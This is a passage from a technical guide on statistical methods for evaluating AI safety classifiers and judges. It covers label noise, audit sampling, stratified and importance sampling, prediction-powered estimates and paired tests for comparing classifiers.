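3. Use the remaining part of each group to estimate the excess at each threshold, and subtract it from the bound. If the estimate is negative, subtract nothing.
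4. Choose the lowest threshold whose adjusted bound is within the limit.

Yao and colleagues tested a method adjusted for wrong labels in simulations with 2,000 items per label, where 5% of the labels in each group were wrong. They set a 10% limit on false positives and accepted a 10% chance of exceeding it. The ordinary rank method never exceeded the limit but missed 27% of harmful items. The adjusted method missed 20% and exceeded the limit in 9% of runs. On a public collection of emails with deliberately corrupted labels, the adjusted method reduced the share of missed spam from 15% to 12% for one type of classifier and from 31% to 23% for another.

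The adjustment is risky if the operator overestimates the label noise. When Yao and colleagues assumed that 7% of labels were wrong instead of the true 5%, the method broke the limit in 46% of runs. When they assumed 3%, it broke the limit in 0.5% of runs and missed 23% of harmful items. Operators should therefore use a figure they are confident is too low, since even an unbiased estimate will often be too high.

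Estimating the noise from the mislabelled data alone requires further assumptions, because different combinations of noise levels and true score distributions can produce the same data. Zhang and colleagues assume a particular mathematical relationship between the class distributions. Both methods also assume that labellers are equally likely to mislabel any item of a given class. That is doubtful for safety data, where mistakes probably concentrate on borderline items. If the mislabelled harmful items score lower than typical harmful ones, the method subtracts too much and can set the threshold too low.

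Rechecking labels relies less on such assumptions. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) uses a limited number of new labels to find and remove harmful items from the calibration set. This improved detection, but the thresholds often remained stricter than necessary when there were very few new labels.

### Designing the audit sample

An audit sample is a set of items that people label carefully to measure a judge's error rates or check a test set's labels. Evaluators should draw it at random from all the items, including those the judge called harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only replies that a judge had called harmful, because most of the others were refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. Evaluators can reduce this cost by sampling the items called harmful and those called harmless at different rates, then weighting each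 label by the number of items it represents. If they label 200 of the 940 attacks that a judge called failures, each label represents 4.7 attacks.

Labellers shouldn't see the classifier's score, the judge's verdict or the name of the system, since any of these could influence them. They do need to see the original request. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers saw the unaltered request beside the model's reply, so they didn't have to work out what a disguised prompt was asking for.

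Two people should label each item independently, with a policy expert settling disagreements under a written rule. Overall agreement is a poor measure of label quality when harm is rare, because two people who each label a random 1% of items harmful will still agree on about 98% of all items. Agreement on the items that at least one person called harmful is more informative. If experts still disagree about some items after discussion, the policy may be unclear, and evaluators can report the rate twice, counting those items first as harmful and then as harmless.

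To compare systems, the sample should include enough items from each system and each type of attack to estimate the judge's error rates separately. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge's specificity is above 99.5% requires 598 independent failed attacks with no false positives. A smaller sample can still reveal a large difference between systems, but it is not enough to correct a rate well below 1%.

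Evaluators should compare the judge with the human labels item by item. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a judge can report the same overall success rate as people while being wrong about individual replies. False positives and misses that happen to cancel out at one success rate won't cancel out at another. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend using a different judge for the final evaluation from the one that guided the attack, because the attack may exploit the first judge's mistakes.

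Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden index for each system, with intervals, and saying whether the systems used the same correction. Publishing the uncorrected rate as well would let readers redo the correction if a later audit finds different error rates for the judge.

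## Getting more precision from the same labelling budget

When harm is rare, even 5,000 expert labels can give an imprecise estimate. Evaluators should first find out where the variance in their estimate comes from. They can then get more precision from the same number of expert labels by choosing more carefully which items to label, or by combining human labels with cheaper ones from a model. Testing two classifiers on the same prompts also helps when only the difference between them matters.

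### Variation between requests and between runs

Suppose evaluators send a set of harmful requests to a chatbot and measure how often it gives a harmful reply. The result would change if they drew different requests. It would also change if they sent the same requests again, because the chatbot words its replies partly at random. Miller shows that these two sources of variance add up. With *n* independent requests and *K* runs of each,

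$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where *x* is a request's true chance of getting a harmful reply and σ² is the variance between runs of that request. Adding requests reduces both terms, but adding runs reduces only the run-to-run term.

In Miller's example, the questions in a test have success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average run-to-run variance is 1/6. Running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance between questions remains.

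For attacks, repeated runs help more when requests have similar chances of getting through. If 8% of requests always get through and the rest never do, repeated runs add no precision. If every request has the same 8% chance, running each one five times is as good as testing five times as many requests. Under the Beta distribution used earlier, where chances vary around an average of 8%, differences between requests account for 29% of the variance, so repeated runs can remove at most 71%.

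With that distribution and 500 independent requests, five runs of each would lower the standard error from 1.2 percentage points to 0.8. Running 2,500 different requests once each would lower it to 0.54. Repeated runs are therefore worthwhile only when new requests are expensive. If a new request costs *c*<sub>item</sub> to write and check, and each run costs *c*<sub>run</sub> to produce and judge, the best number of runs is

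$$K=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{run}}}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{\text{Var}(x)}}$$

Run-to-run variance is 2.5 times the variance between requests here, so five runs per request are best if a new request costs ten times as much as a run. Evaluators can estimate both variances from a pilot with at least two runs per request.

A classifier that always gives the same text the same score has no run-to-run variance to remove. Rerunning the hypothetical classifier on its 500 adversarial prompts would produce the same 40 misses. But a chatbot's replies vary between runs, as do the verdicts of a judge or classifier that writes out its reasoning.

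Repeated runs of a judge, like a majority vote among people, remove random errors but not consistent ones. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model graded each reply five times, and its verdicts were split on 341 replies. A person who labelled those replies without seeing the verdicts agreed with the grader on only 56% of them, compared with 79% of the 80 replies they labelled on which all five verdicts matched. More runs might settle the split verdicts but would be unlikely to change the unanimous ones that the person disagreed with.

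Evaluators who want to find failures rather than estimate a failure rate can concentrate their runs on the prompts that seem most likely to produce them. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a few runs and the similarities between prompts to rank the prompts that haven't failed yet. The highest-ranked prompts then get more runs. A failure rate calculated from those prompts alone would usually overestimate the rate for the whole set.

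### Token probabilities and temperature

If a model answers with a single word and no written reasoning, evaluators can remove run-to-run variance without extra runs by using the probability it gave that word as the score. Miller recommends this where possible. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, it gives the full two-thirds reduction from one run.

Adding up a safety classifier's probabilities to count detections works only if the product samples its answer from those probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives the word "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 for a harmful prompt. A product that samples the answer flags this prompt 60% of the time, so the prompt should add 0.6 to the count. A product that flags only prompts with a probability of at least 0.7 never flags this one, so the prompt should add zero.

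Lowering the model's temperature also makes its answers more repeatable, but Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model answering true-or-false questions always gives its more likely answer, so success probabilities above one half become 1 and those below become 0. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run at the original temperature also has a total variance of 1/4, so lowering the temperature doesn't improve precision, and extra runs can no longer reduce the variance.

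Setting the temperature to zero can also shift the average score. If the success probabilities are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average is 67% at the original temperature and 75% at zero. In a safety test, the shift could easily hide harm, because a request that gets a harmful reply 8% of the time at the original temperature would probably count as safe at zero.

### Stratified sampling by score

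Choosing which items to label matters most when harm is rare. In a million prompts from the invented traffic, the classifier leaves about 990,000 unflagged, of which 80 are harmful. The operator doesn't know how many harmful prompts were missed and has a budget of 5,000 labels to estimate the number.

A simple random sample of 5,000 unflagged prompts would contain 0.4 harmful ones on average. About two thirds of such samples would contain none and give an estimate of zero. A sample with one harmful prompt would give an estimate of 198. The standard error is about 126, which is larger than the number the operator is trying to estimate.

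The classifier's scores can help, because missed prompts tend to score just below the threshold. Suppose 60 of the 80 are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged prompts. In stratified sampling, the operator divides the prompts into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and scales up each result separately. If stratum *h* has *N<sub>h</sub>* prompts, *n<sub>h</sub>* labels and a share *p<sub>h</sub>* of harmful prompts, the estimated total and its standard error are

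$$\hat T=\sum_h N_h\hat p_h,\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_h\frac{N_h^2S_h^2}{n_h}},\qquad S_h=\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

Neyman allocation gives each stratum a number of labels proportional to *N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>*, its size times its standard deviation. *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains that this minimises the variance for a fixed number of labels. Here *N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>* is 772 for the high-scoring stratum and 4,427 for the rest.

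| Allocation of 5,000 labels | Top 10,000 prompts | Other 980,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 50 | about 4,950 | 126 |
| Equal | 2,500 | 2,500 | 90 |
| In proportion to harmful prompts | 3,750 | 1,250 | 126 |
| Neyman | 743 | 4,257 | 74 |

Neyman allocation is as precise as a simple random sample with nearly three times as many labels. These figures ignore a small correction for sampling without replacement.

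Allocating labels in proportion to the number of harmful prompts in each stratum is no better than simple random sampling. It gives too few labels to the low-scoring stratum, which contains only 20 of the 80 misses but is 98 times as large as the other stratum. Neyman allocation gives the low-scoring stratum 85% of the labels, and it still accounts for 85% of the variance.

Even a sample of 4,257 labels has only an 8% chance of including one of those 20 prompts, and finding one would add 230 to the estimate. If the sample includes none, the estimate will usually be near 60 and the formula will give the low-scoring stratum a standard error of zero. An exact bound is safer whenever a test finds no misses. Here, with no harmful prompts among the 4,257, the 95% upper bound is about 690 misses in that stratum.

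The operator could skip the low-scoring stratum and label only the top 10,000, but the result would cover only about 60 of the 80 misses. A better way to reduce the uncertainty is to rank the unflagged prompts with a slower, more accurate model. If that model put 78 of the 80 misses in the top 10,000, Neyman allocation would give a standard error of 32.

Neyman allocation also requires knowing how common harm is in each stratum, which is what the operator is trying to find out. A bad guess can make the estimate less precise. An operator who believed the low-scoring stratum contained almost no harm and gave it only 100 labels would have a standard error of 443. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found that Neyman allocation could do worse than simple random sampling when it relied on a model's uncalibrated predictions, but consistently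 did at least as well after calibration. TS-Neyman instead updates the allocation as labels arrive.

Evaluators also stratify by an automated judge's verdict. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used human labels on 400 replies from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro across five harm domains, balanced between replies the judge classified as successful attacks and those it didn't. If the judge classifies few replies as successful, labels from a balanced sample need the same weighting as an audit sample, or the judge's miss rate will look too low.

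### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives every item its own chance of selection. If each draw picks item *i* with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, the estimated number of harmful items from *n* draws is

$$\hat T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{draws}}\frac{y_i}{q_i},\qquad \text{Var}(\hat T)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{\text{all items}}\frac{y_i}{q_i}-T^2\right)$$

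The weight 1/*q<sub>i</sub>* makes the estimate unbiased because an item that is twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much each time. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of probabilities, as long as every item that could be harmful has some chance of selection.

The choice of probabilities does affect the variance, and one very small probability can ruin the estimate. Suppose one of the 80 missed prompts has such a low score that each draw has only a one-in-100-million chance of picking it. In a sample of 5,000, that prompt would add 20,000 to the estimate if it appeared. It would almost never appear, so the estimate and its calculated standard error would usually look fine. But this prompt alone makes the true standard error at least 141, which is larger than that of a simple random sample.

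The usual remedy is to set a minimum sampling probability for every item. If the operator makes half of the draws uniformly at random and half according to the scores, no weight can be more than twice what it would be in a simple random sample. The standard error is then at most about 41% larger than that of a simple random sample, however bad the scores are.

When harm is rare and a model gives each item a well-calibrated probability of harm, sampling items in proportion to the square root of that probability works best. Sampling in proportion to the probability itself is no better than simple random sampling, for the same reason as in the table. Raw scores are usually not probabilities, so operators need a pilot to decide how strongly to favour high scores.

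*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to policy-violating content. The selection weight is the number of views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant, which keeps unscored content in the sample. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone.

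In their simulation of 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, with 10,000 labels, including the score made the 95% interval 46% narrower. Getting the same narrowing without the score would have taken about 3.4 times as many labels. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations, because a handful of huge weights dominated each estimate.

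The effective sample size gives a warning of this problem. For weights *a<sub>i</sub>*, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

One weight of 100 among 99 weights of 1 reduces the effective sample size from 100 to about 4. In the simulation, using the fourth power reduced it to about 1% of the number of labels. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63% because they found fewer violations, but the effective sample size hardly changed. They therefore also monitor the number of violations in the sample. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate even with the degraded score.

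Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes, since one harmless item wrongly labelled as a violation can count as thousands of violations. When Pinterest's estimate rises sharply, experts check the violations that contribute most to it before accepting the rise as real.

Importance sampling can also reduce run-to-run variance when a chatbot rarely gives a harmful reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful reply to a single request by sampling replies from a different model and weighting each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampling model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that sampling from altered models that give harmful replies more often takes far fewer samples than sampling from the original model.

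### Combining human labels with a judge's

Evaluators often have a few hundred human labels and a model judge that can label everything else. They can use the judge's verdict as a control variate, a quantity that correlates with the one they want to estimate and whose average they know much more precisely.

Suppose people label *n* random attacks as successes or failures, and the judge labels those and another *N*. Let *Ȳ<sub>n</sub>* be the success rate according to people, and let *f̄<sub>n</sub>* and *f̄<sub>N</sub>* be the judge's rates on the two sets. The combined estimate is

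$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n)$$

If the judge's rate is lower on the human-labelled attacks than on the others, the human-labelled attacks probably happened to include too few successes, so the formula adjusts the human rate upwards. Both sets come from the same population, so the two judge rates are equal on average and the adjustment adds no bias, however inaccurate the judge is.

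Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use this estimate with λ = 1. They extend the idea from averages to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and note that survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator. For any λ fixed in advance, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=\frac{\text{Var}(Y)-2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,f)+\lambda^2\,\text{Var}(f)}{n}+\frac{\lambda^2\,\text{Var}(f)}{N}$$

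With λ = 1, the method does better than human labels alone only if

$$\text{Cov}(Y,f)>\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac nN\right)\text{Var}(f)$$

A poor judge can therefore make the estimate worse. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by choosing the λ that minimises the variance:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)},\qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*})=\frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right)$$

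where ρ is the correlation between human labels and the judge's verdicts. A useless judge gets a λ of zero, which leaves the human labels alone. With large samples, the tuned method is never less precise than human labels by themselves.

For example, suppose people label 300 attacks and count 28% as successes. The judge counts 29% of the same attacks as successes, and 30.5% of another 10,000 attacks. With λ = 1, the estimated success rate is 29.5%. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the true rate is 30%, the best λ is 0.82, which gives an estimate of 29.2%. The 300 human labels then give as precise an estimate as about 980 would without the judge.

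The same judge helps much less when attacks rarely succeed:

| True success rate | Judge's specificity | Standard error, human labels alone | With λ = 1 | With tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.95 | 2.65 points | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| 1.2% | 0.95 | 0.62 points | 1.29 | 0.58 |
| 1.2% | 0.999 | 0.62 points | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The middle row matches the earlier example of a corrected judge, where most of the reported successes were false positives. Using such verdicts with λ = 1 doubles the standard error. Even so, the tuned estimate is much more precise than the corrected rate, which had a standard error of 2.0 points with the same number of human labels. A normal interval still isn't safe at such a low rate, because 300 attacks would include only three or four successes.

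Fairly high agreement with human labels may also improve precision only slightly. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time about which of two replies was better. If both choices are equally common and the model's mistakes are symmetric, the correlation between its choices and people's choices is only 0.37. Tuning λ could then reduce the variance by at most 13%, while setting λ = 1 would increase it by at least 27%. The paper's method trains a second model to predict when GPT-5.2 will agree with people, and uses those predictions to filter GPT-5.2's labels.

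### Estimating detection and false-positive rates

A classifier's detection rate is harder to estimate this way than an overall success rate, because nobody knows which unlabelled items are harmful. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, let a helper model give each item a probability of being positive. An item with a probability of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a positive item and 0.7 of a negative one. The helper's version of the detection rate at threshold *t* is

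$$\hat D^{f}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1(S_i>t)\,f_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where *S<sub>i</sub>* is the classifier's score and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the helper's probability. They calculate this on the labelled items and on all items, then use the difference to adjust the detection rate from human labels. Replacing *f<sub>i</sub>* with 1 − *f<sub>i</sub>* gives the false-positive rate, and they derive a similar adjustment for AUROC.

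One test of the method used density to tell red wine from white in a set of about 4,500 wines, with between 20% and 30% of them labelled. The standard error fell from 2.6 percentage points to 1.2 for the detection rate, and from 1.1 to 0.5 for the false-positive rate. Both were close to the standard errors that labelling every wine would have given. The helper had an AUROC of 0.996, so an evaluator with a less accurate helper should expect a smaller gain.

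In their simulations, even a helper that gave random numbers reduced the variance of the detection rate and the false-positive rate, because the full dataset shows exactly how many items the classifier flags, and that count alone gives some information about both rates. Random numbers didn't reduce the variance of the AUROC.

The classifier's own score can serve as the helper if it is between 0 and 1. It can't improve an estimate of the classifier's Brier score, though, because using the score as the helper's probability makes the predicted squared error zero for every item, which leaves nothing to adjust with.

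These methods can't make up for a sample with almost no harmful items. If the operator in the earlier example labels 5,000 random unflagged prompts and uses a helper whose only information is the correct rate of harm in each stratum, the variance of the estimated number of misses falls by less than 1%. When harm is this rare, choosing better prompts to label helps far more than adjusting the estimate afterwards.

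The two approaches can be combined. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) applies Neyman allocation to the judge's errors instead of the outcomes. Evaluators then label more examples from strata where those errors vary most, even if harm is more common elsewhere.

The helper has to be independent of the labels used to correct it, because a model looks more accurate on labels it was trained on than it is on other items. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) is for evaluators who have no ready-made helper. It splits the labelled data into parts, trains a helper on some and measures its errors on the others, rotating the parts so that every label is used for both training and correction. In the paper's simulations, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than setting aside one part of the labels for training.

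Researchers have begun to apply these methods to safety. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) includes prediction-powered tests in its experiments, which use imperfect judges to certify a toxicity classifier and the safety of a language model. The formulas here assume independent items, so evaluators should calculate a clustered standard error from the adjusted results when attacks are built from shared templates.

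### Active testing

Active testing chooses items to label one at a time, using the labels collected so far. In *Active Testing* (2021), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues train a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the tested model's error on each unlabelled item. They then draw the next item at random, giving items with larger predicted errors a higher chance, and can retrain the surrogate after each label.

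An unweighted average would overstate the error, because the method deliberately seeks out difficult items. If *M* is the number of labels, *N* is the number of items in the pool and *q<sub>m</sub>* is the probability of the *m*-th choice, Kossen and colleagues weight its error by

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

The weight is 1 if every remaining item was equally likely to be chosen. All weights approach 1 as the labels come to cover the whole pool, so the estimate approaches the exact average error. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum selection probability to keep any weight from becoming too large.

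Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on two simpler image datasets, and about half as many on a harder one with 100 categories. The image classifiers tested made errors fairly often, so the savings may not carry over to very rare misses.

The surrogate should differ from the model being tested, because a model's own uncertainty doesn't reveal the mistakes it makes with confidence. For a safety classifier, those mistakes include harmful prompts with very low scores. For one image classifier trained on only 250 examples, choosing items by the classifier's own uncertainty was worse than random sampling. The best surrogate was a random forest, a simpler model that needs less compute. Kossen and colleagues found that a group of separately trained models was a reliable surrogate.

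Choosing items adaptively complicates prediction-powered methods. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most applications of these methods to AI evaluation assume evaluators choose items without looking at earlier results. Its method for ranking models by human preference allows adaptive choices.

### When the helper model is wrong

A wrong helper makes some methods less precise and others biased:

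| Method | Unbiased if the helper is wrong? | Effect of a bad helper |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | Yes | Labels go to the wrong strata |
| Importance sampling or active testing, with weights | Yes | A few weights become very large |
| Prediction-powered estimate, λ = 1 | Yes | Can be less precise than human labels alone |
| Prediction-powered estimate, tuned λ | Nearly, with enough labels | Little or no gain |
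| Judge's labels alone | No | The judge's errors go straight into the rate |
| Surrogate's predictions for unlabelled items | No | The surrogate's errors go straight into the rate |

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) belongs in the last row. It extends active testing by using the surrogate to estimate the classifier's errors on unlabelled items. This can be more precise than weighting when the surrogate is good, but unlike weighting, it doesn't protect against a bad surrogate.

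A "yes" in the table requires correct human labels and random selection with known probabilities. Tuning λ on the same labels adds a small bias that shrinks as the number of labels grows. Ratios of weighted totals, such as Pinterest's estimate, have a similar bias, which can be noticeable when a few weights dominate. In the simulation that used the fourth power of the risk score, the average estimate was 7.5% above the true rate.

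Evaluators should save each item's selection probability along with its label. If a sample favoured suspicious prompts, its raw share of harmful items will overstate how common harm is, and evaluators need those probabilities to correct the estimate.

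## Comparing two or more classifiers

Suppose the operator of the invented classifier, A, is considering a replacement, B. On the same 500 adversarial prompts, A catches 460 and B catches 445, so A leads by 3 percentage points. A may be better at recognising attacks, or it may flag more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones, or these prompts may happen to suit it.

### Matching the false-positive rates

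Comparing classifiers' detection rates is fair only if they have the same false-positive rate on the same harmless prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) ranks ten freely available classifiers by accuracy on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. The classifiers ran at their default settings, and their false-positive rates ranged from 1% to 36%.

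That range weakens some of the study's conclusions, including that smaller models can beat larger ones from the same family. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B was 60% accurate, while the larger LlamaGuard-3-8B was 48% accurate. But the smaller model allowed only 64% of harmless prompts, and the larger one allowed 97%. If they flagged all the rest, their false-positive rates were 36% and 3%. Flagging a random third of the prompts the larger model allowed would raise its false-positive rate to about 36% too, and its detection rate from 22% to about 48%. Lowering its threshold instead would probably detect more at that false-positive rate, and might match the smaller model's 58%.

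Young also wrote 145 new prompts and suggests using two classifiers against unfamiliar attacks because their accuracy fell least on these prompts. But those two also allowed the fewest harmless prompts, so they may just flag more prompts of every kind.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by setting every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before comparing the classifiers on attacks. This also kept the data for setting thresholds separate from the attacks.

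*Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, compares detectors at matched false-positive rates but picks each threshold on the same prompts it uses to compare them. The developers call this double-dipping and say it slightly overstates their scores. For three sets of attacks, a competitor had published no false-positive rate, so the developers assumed 1%.

Thresholds set on separate data still match the classifiers' false-positive rates only approximately. *FARE* (2026) reports that, with a 0.1% target and 10,000 calibration items, the true false-positive rate is between 0.048% and 0.171% for 95% of calibration sets. The invented classifier's detection rate rises by 12 points as its false-positive rate goes from 0.1% to 1%. At that slope, using separate calibration sets of this size for A and B would add a standard error of about 2.4 points to the difference in detection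 rates. Using one calibration set for both usually adds less error, because a sample with unusually low scores tends to lower both thresholds.

A bootstrap interval can account for uncertainty in the thresholds. In each repetition, evaluators resample the calibration items, reset both thresholds, resample the test items and recalculate the difference between the classifiers. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) resamples calibration draws and test items 5,000 times to get an interval for a detection rate.

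### Pairing the results

Suppose both thresholds are now fixed, with a false-positive rate of 1% for each classifier. The results on the 500 adversarial prompts are:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 435 | 25 | 460 |
| A misses | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 445 | 55 | 500 |

If A and B had been tested on different prompts, the variances of their detection rates would simply add up. The standard error of the difference would be 1.85 points, and the *p*-value about 0.10. (The *p*-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the classifiers were equally good. By convention, a result below 0.05 counts as significant.)

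But they faced the same prompts, and mostly found the same ones hard. Miller recommends calculating the difference for each item first. Score a prompt 1 if only A catches it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. With *b* prompts of the first kind and *c* of the second, the average score is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, which is the difference in detection rates. The average squared score is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance, so the standard error is

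$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

For 25 and 10, this is 1.18 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead is 0.7 to 5.3 points.

McNemar's exact test reaches a *p*-value without a normal approximation. The 465 prompts on which A and B agree don't favour either classifier. If the two are equally good, each of the other 35, called discordant prompts, is equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The two-sided *p*-value is the chance that 35 tosses split at least as unevenly as 25 to 10:

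$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{35}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{35}=0.017$$

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-*p* version of the test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value and gives 0.011 here. In 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no true difference, the exact test gave a false positive only 2% of the time on average, so it also misses real differences. The mid-*p* test averaged 3.5% and never went above 5%.

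They advise against ever using the exact test or the approximate test with a continuity correction. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant prompts and the corrected approximate test otherwise. It puts every system that isn't significantly worse than the leader into a "top group", so an overly cautious test makes that group too large.

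Pairing mattered in Young's results. The top two classifiers had accuracies of 85.3% and 82.8%, with overlapping intervals, and an unpaired test would give a *p*-value of about 0.07. McNemar's test, which is paired, gave a *p*-value below 0.001. A value that low is possible only if the two classifiers differed in correctness on at most about 120 of the 1,445 prompts.

Pairing reduces the margin of error less when classifiers make different mistakes. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested how well models judge 324 actions proposed by computer-use agents. GPT 5.1 was 3.1 points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a paired bootstrap margin of error of 6.2 points. Combining the models' separate margins as if the samples were independent would have given 7.5 points. The paired margin implies that exactly one of the two models was right on about a third of the actions.

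### When prompts share a template

McNemar's test assumes that the discordant prompts are independent. Suppose instead that A's 25 extra catches come from four templates, which contribute 9, 8, 5 and 3, and B's ten come from three others, which contribute 6, 3 and 1. The totals are unchanged, but A's lead now depends on a few templates.

A permutation test can treat each template as one unit. If A and B are equally good, each template's net result was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Evaluators therefore flip the signs of whole templates and count how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed 15. The 43 templates with no difference don't affect the total, and the other seven have 2⁷, or 128, possible sign patterns. Of these, 48 give a total at least that far from zero, so the *p*-value is 0.38. If each discordant prompt had come from a different template, the same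 test would give a *p*-value of 0.017.

Evaluators can get an interval by bootstrapping whole templates, keeping A's and B's results together. The clustered standard error of the difference is 3.0 points, which gives a similar interval of about −3 to 9. The original 0.017 still applies to the narrower question of whether A would do better on new requests in these same 50 templates.

Durkalski's version of McNemar's test is a quicker approximation. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used it because each pair of respondents had answered several questions. With *b<sub>k</sub>* and *c<sub>k</sub>* discordant items in cluster *k*, which has *n<sub>k</sub>* items, the statistic is

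$$\chi^2=\frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\left((b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}$$

In the example it equals 15²/225, or 1, which gives a *p*-value of 0.32.

*BELLS-O* used this test on two sets of attacks. The first had up to nine variants of each of 620 base prompts, and clustering multiplied the variance by a median of 1.8. The second built every attack from one of ten base requests, and clustering multiplied the variance by about 53. Of ten comparisons of how well leading systems detect attacks, two were significant only when the test ignored clustering.

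With too few clusters, a sign-flip test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level, even if one classifier leads in every cluster. Five clusters have 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. *OSGuard*'s bootstrap resampled individual actions, although several could come from the same task, so its error margins may be somewhat too narrow.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

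The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. For a paired test, it depends on the share of prompts that are discordant. If evaluators expect a discordant share ψ and want to detect a difference δ, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\psi-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

for 80% power at the 5% level.

| Expected discordant share | Prompts to detect 3 points | Prompts to detect 1 point |
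|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 3,900 |
| 7% | 600 | 5,500 |
| 15% | 1,300 | 11,800 |

A and B were discordant on 7% of prompts, so detecting a true difference of 3 points would take about 600 prompts, of which about 42 would be discordant. Without pairing, it would take about 1,500 prompts per classifier. In the clustered version of the example, the variance of the difference is 6.4 times as large, so the paired comparison would take about 3,800 prompts, drawn from 380 templates.

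The share of examples on which two classifiers disagree has to be estimated from earlier data. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that agreement between models on one reading benchmark's development data had a correlation of 0.99 with their agreement on its test data. They also estimated that only 46% of the published improvements they examined on standard language benchmarks came from comparisons with adequate statistical power.

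Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. If A's true lead were 1 point, a test with 500 prompts and 7% discordance would detect it only about 13% of the time. A measured lead would have to be at least about 2.3 points to be significant, so every significant lead for A would be more than double the true one.

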